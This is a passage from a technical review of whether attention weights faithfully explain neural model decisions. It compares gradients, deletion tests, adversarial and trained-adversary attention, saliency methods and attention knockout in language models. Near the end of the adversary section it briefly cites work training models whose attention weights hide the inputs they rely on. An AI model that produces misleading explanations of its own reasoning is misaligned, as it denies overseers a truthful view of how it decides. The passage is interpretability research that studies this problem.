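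Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM agrees less because its attention weights apply to states that any word in the text may have influenced. The gradients support this. Let $z$ be the score before the logistic function, $x_t$ the vector of word $t$ and $h_s$ the state at position $s$. With the attention weights fixed, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t\,\frac{\partial (\theta\cdot h_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

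for the averaging encoder and

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \sum_s \alpha_s\,\frac{\partial (\theta\cdot h_s)}{\partial x_t}$$

for the BiLSTM. In the averaging model a word affects the output only through its own state, so its attention weight is a factor in its gradient. In the BiLSTM a word affects every state, so a word with almost no weight can have a large gradient if a heavily weighted state nearby contains information about it.

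Some of the averaging encoder's agreement is therefore automatic and doesn't independently confirm that its weights are faithful. Its question-answering figures also come from models that did markedly worse at the task than the BiLSTM. The BiLSTM's low figures are evidence against treating the weights as a ranking of words, but they don't show whether the weights correctly rank the encoded states.

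### Counting removals until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this more modest claim about states. They left the encoder's output unchanged, set the attention weights of chosen items to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1 and reran only the final classification step. Their models sorted Yahoo questions by topic and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews, with five or ten classes. Some models attended directly to words, while others combined the words into sentence vectors and attended to those.

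Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item. Where it didn't, the two items tended to have similar weights. But in the recurrent models that attended to sentences, for 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. This is surprising because these models typically take a weighted average of ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest this is partly because the sentences are redundant. For example, a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

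They therefore removed items one at a time and counted how many they had to remove before the class changed. They removed items by attention weight, at random, and by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight. An invented four-sentence review shows why the order matters. As before, negative values are evidence of a bad review.

| Sentence | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
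|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | −6 | −1.8 |
| C | 0.2 | −4 | −0.8 |
| D | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | −1.7 |

Removing inputs in order of attention weight turns the verdict positive only after A, B and C are all gone. The gradient with respect to a weight depends on the value that the weight multiplies, so B comes first in the gradient order. Removing B alone makes the verdict positive (0.4 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.1).

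In every model with an encoder, removing items in order of gradient changed the decision sooner than removing them in order of attention weight in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In ten of these 16 models, the gradient order needed fewer removals in more than half of all texts. Still, the attention order often did better than a random order, and attention was a reasonable guide to the single most important item. In 14 of all 24 models, removing the item with the highest weight changed the decision more often than removing the item with the highest gradient. The gradient alone does not reflect how small an item's weight may be. Ordering items by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight corrects this, and often needed slightly fewer removals than ordering by the gradient alone.

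The encoder mattered here too. In models without one, decisions changed after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. Models whose encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours came in between. Recurrent encoders seem to spread the evidence over many states, so no small set is decisive. In some models that attended to words, the decision changed only after a very large share of the items had been removed, and the texts often had hundreds of words. Serrano and Smith doubt that anyone could use an explanation of that length, even if it were the shortest possible. They conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

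### Inputs that count against the decision

In the invented review, sentence A has the highest weight but favours the opposite verdict. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* measured how often this happens in recurrent, convolutional and Transformer models on nine datasets. It counted an error when the effect of removing the top-ranked input contradicted the sign of that input's score, which is always positive for attention weights.

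| Ranking | Yelp reviews | AG News articles | VQA 2.0 (questions about images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

For roughly three in ten texts and four in ten questions about images, the input with the highest attention weight made the model less likely to give its answer. Other common tests of faithfulness did not detect this. On those tests, explanations with many sign errors scored about as well as explanations with none.

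The weight multiplied by the gradient has low error rates partly because of how the test works. This product approximates the change in output when the weight is set to zero, which is one of the three removal methods the test averages over. The errors of the raw weights mislead only people who read a high weight as support for the decision, not those who think it means the input mattered, whether for or against it. But heat maps usually appear with the model's answer, which encourages people to read the highlights as reasons for that answer.

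### Unimportant words in the rankings

Kendall's tau counts every pair of words equally, but most words in a text hardly matter. Suppose two methods agree perfectly on the three most important words of a 20-word sentence and put the other 17 in random order. Of the 190 pairs, 54 include at least one important word, and the methods order all of these the same way. They agree on about half of the other 136, so those pairs roughly cancel out, which leaves a $\tau$ of about 0.28. In a film review of 179 words, the same agreement would give a $\tau$ of only 0.03.

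Jain and Wallace acknowledged this problem but doubted that it explained their results. They argued that noise from unimportant words should also lower the correlation between gradients and deletion, yet on average that correlation was more than 0.2 higher than attention's correlation with either. The exception was the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. However, gradients and deletion both measure an input word's effect through the same encoder, so they may also rank unimportant words alike. Noise is still unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

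*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* avoids the problem by looking only at the most influential word. Its models predict what one party in a sentence feels about another, such as the positive feeling in "I respect my collaborator". People marked the words that express the feeling, here "respect", and the special training penalised attention that departed from these marks. Zhong, Shao and McKeown then masked each word in turn to find the one that most affected the model's confidence, and recorded where that word ranked by attention.

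On MPQA, the corpus behind the raters' 93.3% approval and the 17 tries, the words ranked above the influential one held 69% of the attention weight on average, compared with an expected 50% for a random ranking. The model therefore systematically attended to the wrong words, even though its attention looked convincing. But on GFBF, a smaller corpus of sentences about one thing helping or harming another, the same training cut the number of tries from 8.5 to 2.0 on sentences that the model classified correctly, and 100 marked sentences were enough for most of the improvement.

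Zhong and colleagues suspect that the length of the marked phrases explains the difference. The phrases averaged fewer than two words on GFBF and more than four on MPQA, where they included words such as the "over" in "dissatisfaction over". A model may not need such words, and training it to attend to them makes its attention resemble human marking without making it more faithful.

### Importance measures that disagree with each other

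Comparing attention with gradients makes sense only if gradients are a good standard. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) checked this in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* by comparing five importance measures with each other and with attention. They used a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on two film-review tasks and three sentence-pair tasks.

The measures were LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the real input with its activity on a neutral reference input. SHAP estimates each word's Shapley value for the prediction, using integrated gradients in Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT in Deep-SHAP. For attention, Neely and colleagues used the BiLSTM's raw weights and DistilBERT's attention rollout. The table gives some of their average values of $\tau$ for film reviews (IMDB) and sentence pairs (SNLI).

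| Methods compared | BiLSTM, reviews | BiLSTM, pairs | DistilBERT, reviews | DistilBERT, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

For film reviews on a BiLSTM, the case against attention holds up well, because the other measures largely agree with one another but not with attention. On the Transformer, however, DeepLIFT agreed more closely with attention rollout than with LIME or integrated gradients on all five datasets. Even the two versions of SHAP, which estimate the same quantity, hardly agreed. A low correlation between attention and one of these measures is therefore no evidence there that attention is worse than the others.

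Neely and colleagues also found cases where the correlation between methods was low even though people would notice a similarity. For one film-review sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average $\tau$ between them was 0.01. They cite work that found widespread disagreement even when comparing only the top few words. For sentence pairs, the right ranking may be unclear, because when two words contradict each other, there is no basis for calling one more important.

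They recommend that researchers stop judging attention by rank correlation, which follows from their results. They suggest instead trying several methods and having people check which explanations match human intuition for the task. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies to this proposal because it would select for plausible explanations, and the MPQA experiment shows how far a plausible explanation can be from the word that influenced the model.

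### What deletion tests miss

Deletion seems a safer standard because it measures a real change in the model's output, but part of that change may occur because the model is unfamiliar with text that has missing words. After removing some attention weights, Serrano and Smith rescaled the rest because the average would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way it never did in training.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) estimated the size of the problem by removing words in several ways and measuring the model's accuracy each time. If two methods remove the same number of words but one lowers accuracy more, the extra loss comes from the method of removal. The paper proposes training the model on texts with missing words as well as complete ones, and this did make texts with missing words much less unfamiliar to the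 model. But this training produces a different model, so someone who wants to explain a classifier already in use would have to replace it first.

Removing inputs one at a time can also understate the importance of redundant inputs. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", and either word would be enough for a negative verdict, deleting only one leaves the verdict unchanged, so both words look unimportant. Removing inputs cumulatively, as Serrano and Smith did, shows that the two words matter together, but not how to divide the credit between them.

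Deletion tests can also fail to separate explanations that differ. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied three gradient-based methods to neural networks that plan vehicle routes. Altering the location that the plain gradient ranked highest changed the network's next decision in about half of all steps. The three methods' success rates differed by at most two percentage points, yet the methods emphasised different kinds of features. A good deletion score shows that the top-ranked inputs matter to the model, but several quite different explanations can score well. In their survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022, since updated with papers up to 2025), Saha, Majumdar and Mitra say that methods for evaluating explanations have yet to mature.

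### Saliency methods as a replacement

Bastings and Filippova advise using saliency methods instead of attention, a group that includes gradients, deletion and relevance propagation. These methods usually cover the whole computation, from the word vectors to the output for a particular class, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle. They consider convenience a poor reason to prefer attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code in a standard library. They also cite work on translation in which saliency methods matched words across languages better than attention weights did.

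They acknowledge that this argument depends on a particular goal and reader. They mention a study in which people completed a task faster when shown weights from specially trained attention than when shown untrained or random weights. If speed is the aim, an unfaithful highlight may be good enough. They also consider the role of attention inside a network a legitimate research subject in its own right.

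A more serious difficulty is that "use saliency methods" doesn't say which one. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse a particular method, and they note that some are unreliable or violate basic requirements. Neely and colleagues' later results suggest that the choice matters a great deal, at least for Transformers, because switching from integrated gradients to DeepLIFT often gives a very different ranking. This objection doesn't refute the argument that attention covers only part of the computation. But a method that covers all of it can still give an unfaithful explanation, and Bastings and Filippova concede that a list of scores for single words can hardly explain a deep network fully.

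Evidence from text classifiers may also exaggerate how poorly attention explains decisions. According to Bastings and Filippova, Vashishth and colleagues object that a classifier for single texts hardly needs attention, since random weights barely affect its performance, while uniform weights make a translation model much worse. It is unsurprising that attention weights match input importance poorly in a network that can do without them, and the match could be better in a network that depends on them.

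### Comparisons on Transformers

Most later methods for Transformers combine attention with other information about the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, lists attention rollout and a version of relevance propagation as the two standard methods. Relevance propagation starts with the score for one class and passes it backwards through the network. Each layer divides the score it receives among its inputs, so the total stays the same. Unlike rollout, relevance propagation accounts for the feed-forward networks between attention layers and gives a separate explanation for each class.

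Research on image models shows the same trend. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, describes raw attention as only a partial view of how information flows and lists several methods that weight attention maps by the gradients of the chosen class.

These combinations also do worse in deeper models. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* reports that multiplying attention by its gradient produced more sign errors on Transformers than on simpler models. Adding layers to recurrent and convolutional classifiers increased errors for almost every method, including those based only on gradients.

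One recent comparison favours attention. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) computed importance maps for a translation model and built each map into the attention of a second model, the student, which learned to reproduce the first model's translations. A map that captures what the first model used should make this easier. The most helpful maps came from attention and from Value Zeroing, which blanks out a token's value vector and measures the effect. For translation from German, French and Arabic into English, both raised the student's score by 20 to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap between translations. The gradient-based methods ranked lower, and a version of SHAP ranked last.

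This result supports Vashishth and colleagues' point that attention may be more informative in translation. But the student receives every map through its own attention layers, which may favour maps made of attention weights. The experiment also measures how much a map helps the student copy the translations. A map could help by showing which words correspond in the two languages, even if it misses words that influenced the first model in other ways.

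## Tests that replace the learned weights

Gradients and deletion tests measure the effect of changing an input. In the second half of their paper, Jain and Wallace instead kept the input, the trained classifier's encoded states and its output layer fixed, replaced the learned attention weights with others, and measured how much the output changed. If attention weights explain a model's decision, very different weights should lead to a different decision. Often they did not, and the two sides have since argued about what that implies.

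### Shuffled weights

The simpler experiment shuffles the weights. For each text, Jain and Wallace reassigned the learned weights to the words at random 100 times and took the median change in the output. They measured each change by the total variation distance between the old and new output probabilities,

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left|\hat y_{1j}-\hat y_{2j}\right|,$$

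where $j$ runs over the possible answers. The distance is 0 for identical outputs and never exceeds 1. For a yes-or-no decision it is simply the change in the probability of "yes".

The classifier had scored the film review with the highlighted "waste" at 0.01, and shuffling the attention weights changed that score by a median of 0.006. In at least half of the shuffles, the review stayed about as negative as before. Jain and Wallace found many texts like this, including some in which a single word had held a large share of the weight. A reader would take such a heat map to mean that one word decided the classification, but moving that word's weight elsewhere made little difference to the score.

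Two datasets were exceptions. Shuffling changed the output a great deal when the classifier detected diabetes in a hospital discharge summary. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these summaries indicate diabetes almost unmistakably, so the prediction drops when those words lose their weight. The other exception is CNN question answering, where the model picks a person, place or organisation named in a news article. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling disturbed the answers there too.

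The test's result depends on how much the words' values differ. In the three-word review from earlier, the values are −6, −2 and 0, and the five other ways of assigning the weights give outputs between 0.02 and 0.26 instead of 0.01. If the values were −5, −4.5 and −4, no set of weights could change the output by more than 0.01, because every word would support nearly the same verdict. Recurrent encoders can produce states with such similar values, since each state may contain information about the whole text.

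Later work that Bibal and colleagues survey fits this account. Mohankumar and colleagues found that shuffling the attention weights barely changed the outputs of recurrent models on sentiment, question-answering and sentence-pair tasks. When they trained the hidden states to differ more from one another, the weights became more faithful. Tutek and Šnajder likewise attributed unfaithful attention to input tokens having roughly the same influence on the prediction.

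### Searching for the most different weights

In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace searched for what they call adversarial attention, meaning weights as far as possible from the learned ones that leave the output almost unchanged. They measured the distance between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_1\,\|\,\bar\alpha)+\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_2\,\|\,\bar\alpha),$$

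where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the two sets and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/q_i)$. It is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ or about 0.69, when no input has weight in both sets.

For each text, the search looks for $k$ alternatives to the learned weights $\hat\alpha$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)},\hat\alpha)+\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)}),$$

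on condition that

$$\mathrm{TVD}\left[\hat y(x,\alpha^{(i)}),\,\hat y(x,\hat\alpha)\right]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } i.$$

The first sum increases with distance from the learned weights, and the second increases with distance among the alternatives, so that the search doesn't return the same set $k$ times. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small shifts across many possible answers add up. Jain and Wallace replaced the condition with a heavy penalty for violating it, then counted only the alternatives that met it. For each text, they recorded the largest distance found.

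That distance was often close to the maximum. The search was only slightly harder when the learned weights were concentrated on a few words, and every dataset contained texts with one heavily weighted word and a very different alternative. The diabetes summaries were again the exception, because their alternatives stayed close to the learned weights when the patient had diabetes and were far from them otherwise.

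Jain and Wallace also give one example for each of eight tasks, in which the output changes by 0.001 to 0.006. In the film review, the adversarial weights highlight "was" instead of "waste", and the score remains 0.01. In a question-answering example, the text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The learned weights favour "garden" in Sandra's sentence, while the adversarial weights favour "garden" in John's and change the output by 0.003. Someone who saw only the adversarial weights might conclude that the model had confused the two people. Wiegreffe and Pinter find the result unsurprising, because the state at each position still depends noticeably on the word at that position, and the word is "garden" in both cases.

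As with shuffling, the values affect how far the search can move from the learned weights. In the original three-word review, no weights that meet the tolerance are more than 0.13 from the learned ones. If the values are −5, −4.5 and −4, the search can put all the weight on "movie", which is 0.54 from the learned weights.

Confident predictions also make it easier to find alternative weights. When the model's output is 0.01, a tolerance of 0.01 allows any weights that lower the output, however much the underlying score changes. Some of the distances between the learned and alternative weights may therefore reflect the flatness of the logistic function near 0 and 1.

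### The argument in numbered steps

Jain and Wallace do not set out their reasoning formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Attention weights faithfully explain a decision only if very different weights would have led to a noticeably different output.
2. Putting other weights into a trained model and leaving the rest of it alone shows what the output would have been if the model had attended differently.
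3. For many texts, very different weights put in this way leave the output almost unchanged.
4. The learned weights therefore do not faithfully explain many of the model's decisions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter reject premise 1 for readers who want only a plausible explanation, since a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They accept it for readers who want to know how responsible each input was for the decision. Jain and Wallace concede that a decision can have several plausible explanations, but argue that the model should then highlight all of them, such as every damning phrase in a review that contains several. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies less well to the adversarial heat map in the film review, which highlights "was", a word that would not by itself be a reason to call a film bad.

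More critics reject premise 2. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the part of the network that computes the weights was trained together with the rest, so removing it damages the model under study. Searching for new weights separately for each text also leaves a lot of freedom, because an average film review has 179 weights to adjust and only one number to preserve. Bibal and colleagues quote Ju and colleagues, who say that a model with manipulated weights no longer counts as a trained model.

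Pruthi and colleagues, in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), object that nobody would use the substituted weights as an explanation, because the model never produces them. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their adversarial weights might be unlikely under the model's own attention component. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, in *Why Attention is Not Explanation* (2020), reject the premise on more general grounds about what counts as a cause.

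No one disputes that Jain and Wallace found the weights that premise 3 describes, but researchers disagree about which models the premise covers and how different weights must be to count as "very different". According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues found that altered weights clearly harm translation models and models that judge sentence pairs. This conflicts with Mohankumar and colleagues' results on sentence pairs. Bibal and colleagues note that papers in this debate use different tasks, word vectors and architectures, so it is hard to tell where such conflicts come from.

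### Datasets that do not need attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same kind of recurrent classifier and six of the same datasets, all with yes-or-no decisions. They first checked whether attention helped at all by training a version of each model that gives every word the same weight. The table gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

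| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

On the last three datasets, learned attention made little or no difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped 20 Newsgroups and AG News because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", but kept SST as a borderline case. The effect of learned attention differs by only 0.001 between SST and 20 Newsgroups, so keeping one and dropping the other is somewhat arbitrary.

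If a network does just as well when its attention weights are all equal, we should expect other weights to give the same output, and this result doesn't extend to networks that depend on their attention. It is still a reason for caution about the classifiers it covers, because people can draw heat maps for a topic or sentiment classifier whether or not it needs attention. The comparison is also between two separately trained models, so the one trained with attention may still depend on its learned weights even though the one trained with equal weights may have learned to do without them.

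### Variation between training runs

Wiegreffe and Pinter also criticise Jain and Wallace for not establishing how much attention weights normally vary between training runs. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data give different networks. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in the random seed, which fixes those starting numbers, and compared their attention weights with those of the original model.

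"Attention is not not Explanation" reports that the attention weights on SST were surprisingly similar across random seeds, and gives this as a reason for keeping the dataset. For discharge summaries without diabetes, changing only the seed produced quite different weights. The large distances between the original and adversarial weights on those summaries are therefore less impressive than they look, since ordinary retraining already changes the weights a lot.

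The same result can also count against attention as an explanation. If several equally good models highlight different words in the same summary, a doctor reading one heat map learns about that model's training run as well as about the patient. Each map could still be faithful to its own model, because the models may work differently. The comparison shows how much variation to expect between training runs, but not whether each map is faithful to its model.

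### Learned weights in a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter next used the recurrent model's attention weights in a simple network that, like Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, reads each word without its neighbours. They set the weights in this network's average in advance, kept them fixed during both training and use, and compared weights from several sources. "Adversary" refers to weights from another model, described below, that they trained to attend differently.

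| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

(The figures are F1 scores.)

On all four datasets, the simple network did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself. It even did better than the recurrent model did when that model weighted all words equally. On these tasks, the choice of which words to favour apparently mattered more than processing them in context. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the learned weights are not arbitrary and contain some measure of word importance that does not depend on the model.

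This is good evidence that the weights tend to fall on informative words. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a word can be useful for a task without having driven the recurrent model's decision. The weights also come from a network that has read the whole text, so they may give the simple network information about the right answer that it could not have worked out word by word.

### An adversary trained as a whole model

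The last test responds directly to premise 2. Instead of choosing new weights for each text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the first model's predictions while attending differently. For each text, training minimises

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b),$$

where $a$ stands for the adversary and $b$ for the original model. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on different attention and less on matching predictions. Because a single set of parameters has to serve every text, the adversary can't pick convenient weights for each one. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, as Bibal and colleagues report them, the test belongs with the assumption that models with the same predictions reason alike, whereas Jain and Wallace's belongs with the assumption that one model reasons alike when its predictions are similar.

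Wiegreffe and Pinter tried 10 to 16 values of $\lambda$ on each dataset. The table compares $\lambda=0$, which rewards imitation alone, with the value they used for the adversary in the previous table.

| Dataset | Distance, λ = 0 | Output change, λ = 0 | F1, λ = 0 | Distance, λ = 0.001 | Output change, λ = 0.001 | F1, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.779 | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.690 |
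| Anemia | 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.936 | 0.576 | 0.030 | 0.938 |
| SST | 0.075 | 0.032 | 0.816 | 0.623 | 0.038 | 0.815 |
| IMDB | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |

(Distances are JSD between the two models' attention weights and output changes are TVD, both averaged over texts.)

When training did not reward the imitating models for attending differently, their attention ended up close to the original model's. When it did, the distance between the two rose to between 0.58 and 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69. Accuracy hardly changed on three of the datasets but fell by 0.089 on Diabetes. A milder setting on Diabetes reached a distance of 0.41 with an F1 of 0.775, the same as the original model's.

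Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they call the extent shown in Jain and Wallace's experiment "a considerable exaggeration". At a given distance from the original attention weights, the trained adversaries changed the output more than Jain and Wallace's weights, which were chosen separately for each text. In one example, a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method moved all the weight to one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each.

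Their figures on film reviews seem closer to Jain and Wallace's position than that verdict suggests. The adversary's outputs differed from the original's by 0.022 on average, and about half of that difference was present even when the adversary was trained only to imitate the original. In their joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) interpret the cases where the output changes fastest in two ways. Rapid change can mean that attention is hard to manipulate, which supports using it as a faithful explanation. But if the changes are still small in absolute terms, and the random seed alone moves the weights considerably, the same result counts against using it.

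The adversary's weights did much worse than equal weights in the simple network on SST and IMDB. The exception was Anemia, where the adversary's attention had stayed closer to the original's and a few telling words may have been hard to avoid. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this to mean that ordinary training gives the weights a real connection to the words, which the adversary's weights lack.

On IMDB, the adversary was as accurate as the original model, yet its weights were of little use to a network that processed each word separately. The adversary's encoder had presumably moved the relevant information into other states. A model can therefore predict accurately even if its attention heat map doesn't highlight informative words. Pruthi and colleagues went further and trained models whose attention weights hide inputs that the models rely on.

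### Jain and Wallace's reply

The exchange began with a blog post that set out an early version of the argument in Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper. Jain and Wallace then uploaded a revised version of their own paper, which addresses some of the issues raised in the post. Jain also published a reply, which he and Wiegreffe summarise in their talk. He agreed that researchers should study the attention component rather than a single heat map, but asked why papers then print heat maps for a handful of examples. He also agreed that a decision can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention reveals which of them the model used.

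In the same reply, Jain questioned why anyone would expect a weight to belong to an input word once the encoder has mixed the words together. He added that the original paper assumed an explanation must be faithful but did not make this assumption clear enough.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments do not really show which words caused a model's decision. Suppose a review calls a film both "dull" and "a waste of time", and either phrase alone would have been enough for a negative verdict. The simple network can show that attention tends to land on phrases of this kind, and the adversary can show that another model might highlight the other phrase. Neither test shows which phrase produced this model's verdict, or whether both did.

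By 2023 the two sides had moved closer together. In their talk, Jain and Wiegreffe agree that both searches found adversarial weights, with varying success, and that attention in recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation under conditions that depend on the dataset and the model. They also say that researchers have to justify the criteria they test, because no one has a true explanation to compare against. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), which summarizes Wiegreffe and Pinter's work, takes a similar position and warns against a "one-size-fits-all stance".

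In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) draws a stricter practical conclusion from the same history. She argues that because the evaluations contradict one another, attention is not guaranteed to be a faithful explanation across tasks. Anyone who wants to rely on it for a new classifier has to test whether it is faithful for that classifier.

### Altering the weights in isolation

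Grimsley and colleagues approach the dispute using Woodward's account of causal explanation, from the philosophy of science. On this account, an explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. Testing this requires a "surgical" intervention, which changes the suspected cause while holding fixed everything else that could affect the outcome. For example, if A affects both B and C, and B also affects C, then an experiment on A's direct effect on C must keep B constant.

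They argue that changing attention weights fails this requirement. Attention is the last step of a long computation, and the earlier layers, which produce both the states and the weights, also matter. A word can influence the output through both its state and the weights, and an experiment on the weights alone misses how the two interact. They regard Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about detached weights as an informal version of this point. They also make the smaller criticism that an unintuitive set of weights might reflect a real causal relation, so strangeness alone doesn't make it a wrong explanation.

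They conclude from this that attention weights alone cannot causally explain what a model does, and they advise researchers to look for other kinds of explanation, such as mathematical ones. They therefore agree with Jain and Wallace's title but reject the experiment used to support it.

The objection is convincing for claims about words, but it seems too strong for claims about the weights themselves. In a neural network, an experimenter can hold every state constant and change only the weights. Jain and Wallace did this, and their result is a sound measurement of how much the output depends on the weights when the states are given. Later research has continued to use such experiments. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how intervening on attention heads became a key method for finding causes inside Transformers.

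A replacement test shows more when it covers more alternative weights. Finding one adversarial set that gives the same output shows only that the learned weights are not the only ones that produce it, and algebra already guarantees that such sets exist for a yes-or-no decision on a text longer than a few words. It is more informative to find that nearly every shuffle of the weights leaves the output unchanged. In that case, the encoder had nearly determined the output before attention combined the states, so a heat map of the weights cannot show why the model classified a review as negative instead of positive.

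A large change in the output, as in the diabetes summaries, shows that the output depended on how the weight was distributed. It does not show that the heavily weighted words were responsible, because the weights apply to hidden states that may hold information from elsewhere in the text. Testing this would require changing the words as well and letting the network recompute its weights.

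## Interventions on attention in large language models

A large language model computes far more attention weights than the recurrent classifiers in the early studies. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model by current standards, has 672 heads (28 layers of 24), and each head computes a new set of weights for every token the model generates. A 100-token answer therefore involves 67,200 sets of weights. With so many, the useful questions are which heads mattered, in which layers, and what the model would have done if they had attended elsewhere.

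Generated text adds another difficulty because every token the model produces becomes input for the tokens after it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* traces influence through the generated text as well as directly from the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains facts A and B. The first generated sentence gets 0.9 of its influence from A and 0.1 from B. The second gets 0.1 from A, 0.2 from B and 0.7 from the first sentence. B has twice as much direct influence as A on the second sentence, but including influence through the first sentence gives A a total of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and B a total of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27. Adding indirect influence made existing attribution methods up to 40% more faithful on average. But the method sets negative influences to zero, so it can't show that part of the prompt counted against the output.

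### Attention knockout

Attention knockout blocks one position from reading another. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used it to study how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Let $e_{ij}$ be the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$. To stop a set of positions $T$ from reading a set of sources $S$, the experimenter changes the scores to

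$$\tilde e_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } i\in T \text{ and } j\in S,\\ e_{ij} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

in every head of the chosen layers. Since $\exp(-\infty)=0$, softmax gives the blocked sources no weight and scales up the remaining weights until they sum to 1 again. The text stays the same, and every position outside $T$ can still read the blocked sources. A deletion test, by contrast, removes a word for the whole network.

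Geva and colleagues tested two open language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly. They stopped the last position, where the model predicts the next token, from attending to the subject ("Beats Music" in "Beats Music is owned by"). They did this in nine of GPT-2's 48 layers at a time, or five of GPT-J's 28, and moved this window through the network to find where blocking had the largest effect. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The last position apparently receives information about the relation first and about the subject afterwards.

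Blocking attention connections provides much stronger evidence than a heat map, because it measures a connection's effect regardless of its weight. *METER* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, blocking the answer options from attending to the evidence in layers 1 to 24 lowered accuracy on a causal-discovery task from 0.827 to 0.579. Blocking the same connections from layer 25 onwards left accuracy unchanged on all three tasks tested. A heat map from those late layers could therefore show heavy weights on the evidence that had no effect on how often the model was right.

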